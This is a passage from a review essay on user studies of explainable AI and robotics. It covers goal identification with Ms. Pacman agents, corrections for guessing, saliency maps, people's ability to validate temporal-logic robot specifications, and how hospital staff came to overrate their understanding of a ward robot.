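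The same difficulty affects *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a study of a simulated robot. In virtual reality, 24 people watched the robot drive among five objects for three seconds, then ranked the objects by their importance to the robot. In half the trials, the objects had white outlines, which were thicker around those with more influence on the robot's speed. The researchers took the correct ranking from the same scores that set the thickness of the outlines.

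Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement, is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for a random one. People scored 0.52 with the outlines and 0.42 without. Five objects make ten pairs, so the outlines raised the number of pairs in the right order from roughly 7.1 to 7.6. People did quite well unaided, probably because they assumed that objects close to the robot or in front of it mattered most. The outlines looked the same whether an object made the robot slow down or speed up, so someone who read them perfectly might still not know how the robot would react.

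One remedy is to measure how much of the benefit comes from explanations that give away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) sorts explanations by whether somebody who sees only the explanation can name the action. It then calculates the gain in accuracy within each group and averages the two gains with equal weight.

For example, suppose that 80 of 100 explanations contain the answer and raise accuracy by 40 percentage points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The average gain is 33 points, but the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 22.5. This keeps a method from scoring well just by stating the answer more often. For a robot study, the 5-point gain is probably the most informative figure, because operators need to predict actions they haven't been told about.

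Some researchers save money by using language models in place of participants, but this creates another problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how another AI system would classify texts. On several sets of texts, a model given only a description of the task agreed with the system more than 70% of the time. Adding explanations usually improved the predictions only slightly, apparently because the model was classifying the texts itself.

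Hiding the category names forced the model to rely on the explanations, but the winning explanation simply revealed those names and contained nothing about how the system made decisions.

People can also predict what a robot will do by making a sensible guess, without using the explanation. Most drivers will say that a car changes lanes when a fallen tree blocks its path, whatever explanation they are given. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that the system gets wrong, since a sensible guess is less likely to succeed there. In Kenny's driving study, explanations helped only when the car did something surprising.

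### Four Ms. Pacman agents

Towers later ran the goal test with a larger team in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025). The team trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat the ghosts for a short time.

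One agent earned a point for every dot. Another earned points only for eating energy pills and ghosts. A third earned half a point for every moment it stayed alive, and the last lost half a point for each, so it learned to die quickly. The researchers included this odd goal because a developer may need to spot behaviour that makes no sense to people.

They recruited 100 people online in North America and the UK and paid each £5. Participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods, in random order. Each question showed a moment in a game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants chose that agent's goal from the four and rated their confidence. The researchers removed anyone who failed both questions checking that they understood the survey. The methods were:

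- a video of the agent playing on from a similar moment during its training
- a written summary and chart of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps
- a sentence stating the agent's next action
- a saliency map, which highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action

People who saw the video chose the right goal 53.0% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the reward summary, 28.7% for the sentence and 22.5% for the saliency map. Guessing would give 25%. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine for the reward summary, eight for the sentence and five for the saliency map. If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got at least three right.

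The reward summary's 34.9% is less impressive than it looks. People recognised the agent that was trying to die 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one whose rewards had a minus sign. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. If all the goals had used positive rewards, the method might have scored close to chance.

Even with the video, people often confused the agents. They recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time but the dot-eater only 40.5% of the time, and they mistook the dot-eater for the hunter about as often as they identified it correctly. An agent eating dots will also run into energy pills, so short clips of the two agents can look much the same.

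The test also favours some methods over others. The video and the reward summary cover many steps, while the sentence and the saliency map cover only the next action, which is a poor clue to a long-term goal. Towers had helped develop the two methods that scored highest. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, but it provides little evidence of how well the saliency map would do the job it was designed for.

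### Correcting a score for guessing

A raw score mixes what people know with what they guess. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, and a share c of the guesses are right. Their score s is then k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction:

k = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the video, the corrected score is (0.53 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.37. The table shows the corrected scores and people's average ratings of how well each explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

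| Explanation | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 0.13 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 0.05 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | −0.03 | 3.23 |

The correction makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. A score of 60% on an up-or-down question corrects to only 0.20, which is lower than the corrected score for 53% on a question with four options. In the warehouse study, 85% correct with three options corrects to about 0.78, though people could also answer that they didn't know, so fewer of them probably guessed. El Carme's door question had five options, so a guess is right 20% of the time.

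The score of −0.03 means only that people did slightly worse than expected from guessing, since the share of answers they knew can't be negative. They got about 91 of 400 answers right, while guessing would give about 100, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The formula also assumes that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the options, but real guesses are uneven. With the next-action sentence, people chose "survive" for 144 of their 400 answers and "eat energy pills and ghosts" for only 59. The researchers suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to stay alive. This bias probably explains much of the 46.5% accuracy on the agent whose goal was to survive. It couldn't raise the overall average, because each goal was the right answer equally often, so always answering "survive" would score 25%.

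Chance is therefore only the lowest useful comparison. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a group that sees no explanation, since people may beat chance using general knowledge alone, as they did when ranking objects in virtual reality. They suggest that a plain description of the next action can sometimes serve as this baseline. If the sentence in the Ms. Pacman study counts as one, the video beats it by about 24 percentage points and the saliency map does worse.

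### Why the saliency map misled people

The most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often thought that the agent trying to die was eating dots and that the agent trying to survive was hunting pills and ghosts. This suggests that the saliency map misled people, because their wrong answers would have been scattered if it had merely been unhelpful.

Towers and colleagues explain that a saliency map can reveal a goal only if people and the neural network agree about which parts of the screen matter for that goal. When they disagree, people will repeatedly draw the same wrong conclusion. A highlighted ghost shows that the ghost influenced the agent's move, but not whether the agent was chasing it, fleeing from it or trying to be caught. People have to guess the reason, and will probably choose one that would make sense for a human player.

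Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to prove wrong. They recommend using saliency maps as a source of ideas to test.

People can still use saliency maps to answer the narrower question of what an agent is looking at. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) showed people videos of an agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent had learned to rely on hint pixels on the screen and would be useless without them. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7% of people thought it mainly watched the ball. With saliency maps added, most people correctly said it was watching the hints, and people generally switched from this agent to a second one when judging which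 was more robust. A developer could have used the maps to reject the agent before anyone relied on it.

Combining explanations may also help. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups to study how well they understood an agent that played a strategy game. Only the group that saw both a saliency map and bars showing the expected rewards understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Perhaps the bars showed the agent's purpose, which the map left out.

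### Confidence and accuracy

People in the Ms. Pacman study couldn't tell which explanations helped them. They rated their understanding at 3.56 out of 5 after the video and 3.50 after the next-action sentence, although they were nearly twice as accurate with the video. They rated their understanding lowest after the reward summary, which produced the second-best accuracy. Several wrote that the survey or the explanations were confusing, and Towers and colleagues would improve the descriptions if they ran the study again.

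People's confidence in an answer was a reasonable guide to whether it was right only when they had the video. With the video, unconfident answers were right 31% of the time and very confident ones 60%, excluding a handful of very unconfident answers. With the next-action sentence, very confident answers were right only 21% of the time, below chance and less often than unconfident ones. With the saliency map, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers and got 24% of those right.

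A sentence stating the robot's next action would be the most dangerous for its operator, because it is easy to read and leaves people feeling that they understand. "The robot will turn left" is clear, but a person can invent several good reasons for the turn.

Response times added little. With the next-action sentence, correct answers took longer on average than incorrect ones, perhaps because some people imagined how the move might serve each goal. The other three methods showed no such difference. Gyevnar and Towers describe response time as easy to collect but very noisy.

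### Explanations that people preferred

Earlier work had compared several kinds of explanation and found differences mainly in the ratings. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) asked 286 people 14 multiple-choice questions about the likely preferences or behaviour of imaginary people. An on-screen assistant, pictured as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question and was wrong five times. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation for its suggestions, or none.

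People rated a table of probabilities lowest for explainability among seven kinds of explanation. The highest rating went to a description of how the situation would have to differ for another answer to be right, and it was the only kind that people rated significantly above no explanation. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in the time they took, or in how often they accepted the assistant's advice.

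People who rated their assistant as more explainable tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.15). Silva and colleagues treat this as evidence that explainability improves performance, but it is just as possible that people who found the questions easy also found the explanations clear.

The study also tests the assistant's advice rather than people's understanding of the assistant. The right answers came from common sense, not from the assistant's behaviour, so a person could score full marks while ignoring the assistant. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, which gave them good control over the wording but meant there was no real decision process to understand.

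*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026) asked people to predict the behavior of a physical robot. The small social robot talks with two people at once and has to decide whom to address and what kind of remark to make. One version of its software made both choices in a single step, while another worked in stages, such as deciding whether to start a new topic or respond to the current one.

To explain the software's choices, the researchers trained simple decision trees to imitate it, and a language model turned the relevant branches into a short text. The text describes the trees, so it is accurate only where they behave like the software.

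Twenty people watched recorded conversations online. In the prediction test, each clip stopped just before the robot spoke. People read an explanation with the answer blanked out, then chose whether the robot would address one person or both, and which of several kinds of remark it would make. For four other clips, they answered the same questions without an explanation.

Neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than no explanation. But in 80 side-by-side comparisons, people chose the staged explanation 45 times and the single-step one 23 times, and accepted both or neither in the rest. Nigro and colleagues suggest that explanations can improve people's sense of understanding without immediately helping them predict the robot. They report only that accuracy was similar in all conditions, so readers can't tell whether people were doing well throughout or guessing.

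With only 20 people and two clips for each kind of explanation, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. It was also unfair to people who chose a sensible remark when the robot chose another, since several remarks may be equally reasonable in a conversation. The robot's software gives a probability to every option, so the test could have given the kind of partial credit that Koujalgi and colleagues use.

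### From games to physical robots

All of these tests are easy to run in games, because researchers can freeze a game, return to exactly the same moment, train four agents with four different goals and offer a short list of moves. Few of these things are possible with a physical robot.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) paused a simulated robot halfway through its movement to ask people about it. The study dropped these questions when 15 people used a real robot arm, because stopping the arm mid-movement would have disrupted the interaction and increased the safety risk. It instead measured people's opinions and how much effort it took to control the arm.

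Recordings, which Kenny et al. and Nigro et al. both used, avoid this problem. However, a person watching a clip at home isn't standing next to the robot and has nothing else to attend to. In *Transferring Studies Across Embodiments*, Li (2022) compared people's reactions to confusing conversations with a humanoid robot and with a character on a screen. People behaved similarly in many ways, but their attitudes differed. Li concludes that on-screen studies can supplement robot studies but not replace them.

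A robot arm's next movement could end almost anywhere within reach, so there is no short list of moves for people to choose from. Researchers have to ask a coarser question, such as which of two boxes the arm will pick up, and the options they offer determine both the chance level and the difficulty.

Testing whether people can name a robot's goal is harder still, because training several real robots with different rewards is expensive. With a vision-language-action model, it may be cheaper to give one robot different instructions, hide them, and ask people which instruction it is following. The answer key would need the same caution as in the Ms. Pacman study, because these models sometimes act on the background instead of the instruction.

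People's existing beliefs matter in both settings. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people learned the policies of two simulated robots and then drew the paths the robots would take in new layouts. The correct path was the one that earned the most reward. To stop people relying on what they knew about the world, Narayan replaced mud with yellow squares and charging stations with green hexagons, so they had to learn from the robot's behaviour that it avoided the squares and sought out the hexagons.

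Disguising familiar objects makes for a cleaner test of learning, but nobody can disguise a hospital corridor. A nurse will draw on years of experience with doors to answer any question about a door alert. A realistic test should allow this and include scenes where that experience leads people to the wrong answer, such as a trolley in front of an open doorway.

The percentages from Ms. Pacman are therefore unlikely to carry over to physical robots. People may find a robot arm easier to predict because they can see it reach for something, or harder because it can do so many things. The mismatch between ratings and scores is more likely to carry over, because it also appeared on the El Carme ward and in the virtual-reality study. In the virtual-reality study, showing the beams of the robot's distance sensor raised people's ratings of how well they could perceive, understand and predict it from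 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but did not significantly change how well they ranked the objects.

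## Testing whether people can spot a faulty plan

A nurse who predicts that a parked trolley will set off El Carme's door alert understands the robot's rule. The nurse may also think the rule is bad, because staff wanted to hear about closed doors. Finding a fault like this takes more than predicting what the robot will do. Researchers can test whether people can spot such faults by showing them a rule or a plan and asking whether it will always do what they want.

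### What software can check and what people have to check

A formal specification is a rule for a robot's behaviour written in mathematical logic. Because the rule has an exact meaning, software can prove that the robot will obey it, which is called verification. Validation means checking that the rule is what people wanted. At El Carme, software might prove that the robot sends an alert every time its path search fails. The proof would still hold if a trolley were blocking the doorway, but it would not show whether people wanted an alert in that case.

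*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a 2026 review, describes several ways to produce these rules. Engineers can write the formula themselves, or give structured English or graphical input to software that converts it. Language models increasingly translate ordinary instructions into logic, and other software learns rules from examples of good behaviour. When software writes the formula, someone still has to check that it matches what the user meant.

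*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a planner that turns a person's instruction into a formula and then builds a plan that satisfies it. The plan is guaranteed correct only with respect to that formula, the software's matching of words to real objects, and its model of what the robot's actions do. A person has to check that the translation fits the request. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which is about software written by AI, likewise argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

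Supporters of formal specifications often claim that people can do this checking. Each symbol in a formula has a definite meaning, unlike the numbers inside a neural network, and anyone who knows the notation can put the formula into words.

### Reading a rule aloud

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a common language for such rules. An STL rule sets a condition on measurable quantities, such as distance or speed, and specifies when it must hold. G, for "globally", means the condition holds at every moment in a stated period. F, for "finally", means it holds at at least one moment in the period. U, for "until", means one condition holds until another becomes true.

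Suppose a robot has to cross a grid and reach a goal within 30 steps, without ever coming within one square of a guard. Let d be its distance from the nearest guard and g its distance from the goal, both in squares. The rule is

G[0,30](d > 1) ∧ F[0,30](g < 1)

The sign ∧ means "and". In words, the rule is that the robot is more than one square from the nearest guard at every step from 0 to 30, and is on the goal at at least one of those steps.

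If the first 30 in the rule were changed to 20, the rule would sound almost the same, and a robot that obeyed it might well reach the goal safely. But the robot could also walk into a guard at step 25, and software would still confirm that it had obeyed the rule. To notice the fault, a person has to think of a path that follows the rule and still goes wrong. On some maps there is no such path, and the shorter period does no harm, because all the guards are too far away to reach.

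Rules that software learns from data can be much harder to follow. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes one such formula from an earlier paper. It requires either that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v stays at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490, or that z doesn't stay below 1.69 and y drops below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491. The formula is easy to put into words, but most people still couldn't say from it what the system will do.

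The three MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers looked for evidence that people can interpret such rules. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words such as "interpretable", and found 25 that claimed people could interpret their specifications. Three cited social-science research in support, but none used that research in its method. None of the 25 tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. The count is small and comes from a single search, but user studies are more common even in explainability papers at machine-learning conferences, most of which have none.

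### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test. Their 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops these specifications. Everyone received an introduction to STL notation and answered practice questions with feedback.

The task was based on capture the flag, played on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved and were missing from some maps. Each question showed a starting map and a rule for blue's movements. Participants chose one of three answers:

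- the rule is valid, because blue wins with every plan that obeys it
- the rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it
- the rule is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose

Each person judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60 and rated their confidence in each answer. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorer won another $25.

The rules appeared as raw formulas, as English text with each condition on its own line, or as decision trees, which branch at each condition. AI researchers often regard decision trees as readable without further explanation.

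Participants averaged 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the 60 rules were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. With 62 participants, the average is uncertain by about five points either way, so the group did no better than this strategy and may have done slightly worse.

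Participants usually judged valid rules correctly, but they also usually approved rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. One winning plan isn't enough, because a rule is valid only if blue can't lose. With the shortened guard rule, stopping early would mean approving the rule after finding one safe path to the goal.

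The format made no significant difference to accuracy, even though people tended to prefer the English version, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer and more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, though scores fell slightly as complexity increased. Siu told MIT News (2023) that each rule was equivalent to no more than a paragraph of text, much less than a real system would need.

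People who were more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 people with the most familiarity were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so a manager who asked one of them to check a robot's rules would learn little from how sure they were. These specialists mostly write specifications and prove things about them, and may rarely check one by hand. Siu and colleagues think training in auditing or quality assurance, where people look for ways to break rules, might be more useful, but they didn't test this.

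The researchers don't claim that the 45% figure would carry over to real robots. Participants had never seen the task before, whereas a nurse knows the ward and has some idea how often the robot makes mistakes. The payments also rewarded correct answers but didn't penalise participants for approving a dangerous rule, which would be the more serious mistake in a hospital.

### Making people work through examples

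In *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work out examples for themselves. They justify the effort with software safety specialist Nancy Leveson's remark that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

The game was simpler this time. Blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps while staying more than one square away from red players, as in the guard example. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules, all written as formulas. The researchers left out the English version because earlier work suggested that people rely on everyday habits of interpretation when they read logic in ordinary language.

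One group judged the rules without further help. The other two groups had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the rule.

The group that did not draw paths got 62% right. Those who drew paths got 66% without the software's feedback and 67% with it, although they spent about twice as long on the task. The differences were not significant, but each group had only 13 to 15 people after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point gain.

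The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, up from 45% in 2023. But people now chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing would give 50%. After the usual correction for guessing, the 2023 score is about 0.18 and the 2024 score is 0.30, which reduces the gap from 20 points to 12. The follow-up also used a different game and left out people who gave up, so even this smaller gap isn't good evidence that people had become better at validation. Hurley and colleagues consider an accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

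Approval bias did not clearly recur, since people's accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, but the paths they drew suggest a similar habit. People who wrongly approved a faulty rule were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it, perhaps because they were satisfied once they had found some winning paths. People who correctly rejected a faulty rule were more likely to have drawn a path that broke it. Some of them therefore rejected the rule for the wrong reason, so the 65% may overstate how well people understood the rules.

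One participant described a more promising approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught while obeying the rule, the participant only had to check whether it could fail to reach the goal in time.

### Scoring faulty and sound cases separately

A single accuracy figure can hide a bias toward approving plans. In this invented example, three inspectors each judge the same 100 robot plans, 80 sound and 20 faulty.

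| Inspector | Sound plans approved | Faulty plans caught | Overall accuracy | Faulty plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80% | 16 of 92 (17%) |
| Ben | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Carl, who approves everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80% | 20 of 100 (20%) |

All three score 80%, but Ana misses 16 of the 20 faults and is barely more useful than Carl, who doesn't read the plans. Only Ben makes the robot much safer, though his caution also leads him to reject 16 sound plans that somebody then has to look at again.

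Researchers should therefore report the two percentages separately. If they also want one number, they can average the two, which gives 57.5% for Ana, 80% for Ben and 50% for Carl. Someone who approves every plan averages 50%, whatever the share of faulty plans. This matters more when faults are rare. If only five of the 100 plans were faulty, Carl would have an overall accuracy of 95% by approving them all.

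The same precaution applies to tests that involve no logic. In the search-and-rescue study by Chakraborti and colleagues, for example, people could often be right just by trusting the robot.

### Familiar notation, training and better tools

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that these participants had only a short introduction to an unfamiliar notation and no proper tools. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to this objection, but none tested people with a physical robot.

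Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, provide the best test of whether the notation is to blame. Their 86 participants could all read Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Every participant saw ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether the function's result is right. Some of the assertions rejected correct results, and participants had to say whether each one was accurate.

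Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, about what guessing would give. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For a function that lists the items two lists have in common, 92% recognised the correct assertion and 10% spotted the faulty one. The pattern reversed for a function about matching brackets, where participants caught 82% of the faulty assertions and accepted only 18% of the correct ones.

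More experienced programmers were no more accurate. Plain-English comments explaining the assertions didn't help overall either, just as the English format hadn't in the capture-the-flag study. People were less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment. Kaufman and Murali set out to study the comments and noticed the gap between correct and faulty assertions only during the analysis, so that finding needs confirming. But it is the same bias that Siu and colleagues found, in people who knew the notation well.

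The effect of training has been tested less. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied linear temporal logic, a relative of STL that describes the order of events without clock times. Researchers who knew the logic made errors similar to students' errors, mostly when turning English into formulas.

Some errors come from ordinary language. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose motor is always on until it reaches its destination. Most English speakers would assume the motor then stops. In the rule's formal logic, "until" requires only that the motor runs up to that point, so a robot that never switches it off also obeys the rule. Someone who approved the rule from its English wording would have missed this.

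An online tutor by some of the same researchers gives people practice on misunderstandings of this kind. According to *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (2025), about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025 and got 23% wrong. The most common mistake was assuming that a condition continues when the formula doesn't require it. For example, someone might read "whenever a person is near, the robot moves slowly" as a promise that it will stay slow after the person leaves. The 77% success rate suggests that people who have learned some logic can often read individual formulas. But the questions didn't test whether users could tell if a rule suited its purpose, so the results don't show whether practice helps people catch a faulty one. The 2024 study is still the more direct evidence, though it covers only one session.

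Better tools are the most promising part of the defence because they can replace a hard question with several easier ones. Judging a rule means considering every path it allows, which is much harder than judging a single path. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data and found that people judging whether a single sequence of events obeyed a formula did better than the capture-the-flag participants. More training and having only two answers to choose from also helped them, and they still had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with those that obeyed it.

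Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) built a tool called PICK, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. A language model proposes several formulas for what the user has described, and PICK finds an example that one formula allows and another forbids. The user says whether the example should be allowed, which counts against one of the two formulas. The process repeats until one formula or none is left.

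Participants in the temporal logic tests knew essentially nothing about the subject and never had to read a formula. They typically judged eight examples to choose among three candidate formulas, and 13 to choose among nine. Prasad and colleagues report that having people judge examples worked significantly better than showing them the formulas, and that it helped catch cases where no candidate was right.

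Software can also look for gaps that people overlook. *Intent Formalization* describes a check that alters results known to be correct and tests whether the specification rejects the altered versions. In one evaluation, such automated checks exposed five faulty or mislabelled specifications that human reviewers had missed. With a robot, engineers could record paths that staff had approved, change one so that the robot is next to a guard at step 25, and check whether the rule rejects it. Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest having software show people paths that only just satisfy a rule, since faults are likely to appear in such paths.

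Some researchers now acknowledge that their claims are untested. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a notation that should be easier to read, states that nobody has yet measured this with human readers, and outlines an experiment with software engineers who are new to the notation.

PICK searches for examples on which the candidate formulas disagree, so it can miss a fault they all share, a limitation that matters for robots. Suppose it had two candidates for El Carme's door alert, one based on a failed path search and the other on recognising a closed door. A trolley in an open doorway would set off only the first, so PICK could show that scene to a nurse, who would decide whether the robot should send an alert. If every candidate relied on the path search, they would all treat the trolley in the same way, and the nurse might never see that scene.

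## Testing understanding while people work with the robot

A nurse has time to think when a researcher shows them a photograph of a trolley in a doorway. During a shift, they get the alert while helping a patient into bed, and may never find out whether their idea of how the robot works is right. To learn how well people understand a robot on the job, researchers have to test them there, and more than once, because people's ideas change as they get used to the robot.

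### Five weeks on the ward

Gebellí and colleagues tested understanding at El Carme with nine nurses and 22 nursing assistants, only two of whom had helped to design the robot. Staff filled in a questionnaire before any contact with the robot. Each shift then had a hands-on tutorial, and staff answered the same questionnaire straight afterwards. The robot then worked day and night for five weeks, and the researchers repeated the questionnaire every week. They collected 105 completed copies.

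Staff answered a multiple-choice question on each of six topics. For each answer, they rated how sure they were and said where it came from, such as the tutorial, a colleague or a guess.

The researchers also sorted the topics by whether staff could learn the answer. The tutorial explained what happens when someone presses "I handle it" on a phone. People who worked alongside the robot could see what it does after a closed-door alert. But they could learn how it detects a closed door or a standing person only by pressing "explain me more" during an alert of that type. If self-ratings rose on a topic that nobody had explained, better information could not be the reason.

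Nineteen people filled in the questionnaire both before and after the tutorial. The researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, on which guessing at the test questions would give 0.20.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Explained topics: test score | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Explained topics: self-rating | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Unexplained topics: test score | 0.24 | 0.30 |
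| Unexplained topics: self-rating | 0.16 | 0.41 |

On the topics the tutorial didn't explain, staff's self-ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.41, or from about 2 to 3.5 on the original seven-point scale. Their test scores rose from 0.24 to 0.30, a change small enough to be due to chance. Self-ratings and test scores have no common unit, so the gap between them doesn't measure overconfidence. The important difference is that only the self-ratings clearly rose. The tutorial did teach staff something about the topics it explained, but they still got fewer than half of those questions right just after hearing the answers.

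The same split between self-rated and tested understanding appeared during the deployment. The researchers compared 67 questionnaires with how long each person had been logged in to the robot's app. People with more hours rated their understanding higher, both on topics they could have learned about (a correlation of 0.62) and on topics they couldn't (0.30). Their test scores were barely higher on the learnable topics (0.10, not significant) and lower on the unlearnable ones (−0.40).

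Gebellí and colleagues suggest that scores fell on something nobody had taught because the robot works in ways people don't intuitively expect, and nothing corrects their first ideas. A new nurse who guesses will sometimes be right, but after weeks of watching the robot stop at doorways, the nurse may decide that it looks for a flat surface and then be wrong every time. The phone vibrates for a closed door whether or not that idea is right, so ordinary alerts don't reveal the mistake. Staff also often gave "I guess it" as the source of answers they were moderately sure about.

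These results rest on few questions and few people. Only two topics in the deployment counted as unlearnable, and anyone who had read the robot's explanation of one had only the other left. In the published questionnaire, the tutorial comparison's two questions on explained topics are nearly identical. Because of holidays and shift changes, only about 15 people answered in each round. Some people filled in more than one of the 67 questionnaires, but the correlations treat them all as independent, so the results are less certain than the statistics suggest.

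The comparison by time worked is even weaker. On unlearnable topics, people who had worked with the robot for at least a month rated themselves higher than those who had worked with it for up to a week (0.45 against 0.27) and scored about the same (0.17 against 0.20), but neither difference was significant. The results for the tutorial and for hours of use agree in direction, so I would trust that but not the exact correlations.

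### The illusion of explanatory depth

In psychology, the illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to think we understand how something works better than we do. Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated it in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people first rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower the second time. People overrated themselves more on mechanisms than on facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

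Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely causes. People mistake a memory of having seen something for knowledge of how it works. They can name its main parts, so they assume they know what goes on inside them. They struggle to tell when an explanation is complete, though they can easily tell whether they know a fact such as a capital city. Most people also rarely have to explain anything complicated.

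*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another cause, which fits the ward especially well. People confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. The El Carme tutorial taught staff to use the robot, and afterwards they also felt surer about how it detects things, which the tutorial hadn't covered.

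Chromik and colleagues found the illusion in people who use AI explanations. They studied 40 people under supervision and another 107 online, all playing private lenders. Participants saw 16 loan requests, each with an AI system's estimate of the risk of default and shading that showed how each detail of the request had affected the estimate. Participants felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested them on it.

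In the laboratory, ratings start high and fall when people have to explain themselves, but the ward staff's ratings started low and rose, even though they answered the same quiz repeatedly. One possible reason is that a multiple-choice quiz without feedback lets people pick a plausible answer without producing an explanation or finding out that they were wrong. The illusion is therefore a reasonable guess about the cause, but Gebellí and colleagues didn't test it.

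Researchers could test this by changing the order of the questions, so that a nurse describes what the robot does between reaching a doorway and setting off the phones before rating their own understanding. Anyone who gets stuck after "it sees the door" would probably give a lower and more accurate rating. Gebellí and colleagues warn that suddenly destroying such an illusion of understanding could leave people frustrated and mistrustful enough to abandon the robot, so researchers should be ready to supply the right answer.

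### What satisfaction and trust ratings measure

Many studies of working robots ask people only whether they liked the explanations and trusted the robot, without quizzing them on what they understood. In a recent example, *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged robot guide dog lead 12 people along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians in the way. Two of the participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. As it walked, the robot spoke messages of at most eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right", which a language model wrote from camera and route data.

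Each participant walked with three versions of the robot. One mentioned only obstacles, and another also used the planned route. Both spoke about every three seconds. The third used the route and a longer record of camera footage, and spoke every two seconds. After each walk, participants answered 14 questions about trust and seven about the explanations, on scales from 1 to 5.

People were most satisfied with the explanations from the slower version with route information, rating them 3.74, compared with 3.30 for the obstacle-only version and 3.26 for the more talkative one. Only the difference from the more talkative version remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trust ratings followed the same order, but none of those differences remained significant after the correction.

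Satisfaction and trust had a correlation of 0.949, and Young and colleagues conclude that better explanations are critical for increasing trust. The correlation doesn't establish this, because people answered both sets of questions in one sitting after the same walk, and some of the trust questions were about how well the robot communicated. Someone who trusted the robot because the walk went smoothly might also rate its sentences highly. A correlation this high suggests that the two questionnaires measured the same general impression.

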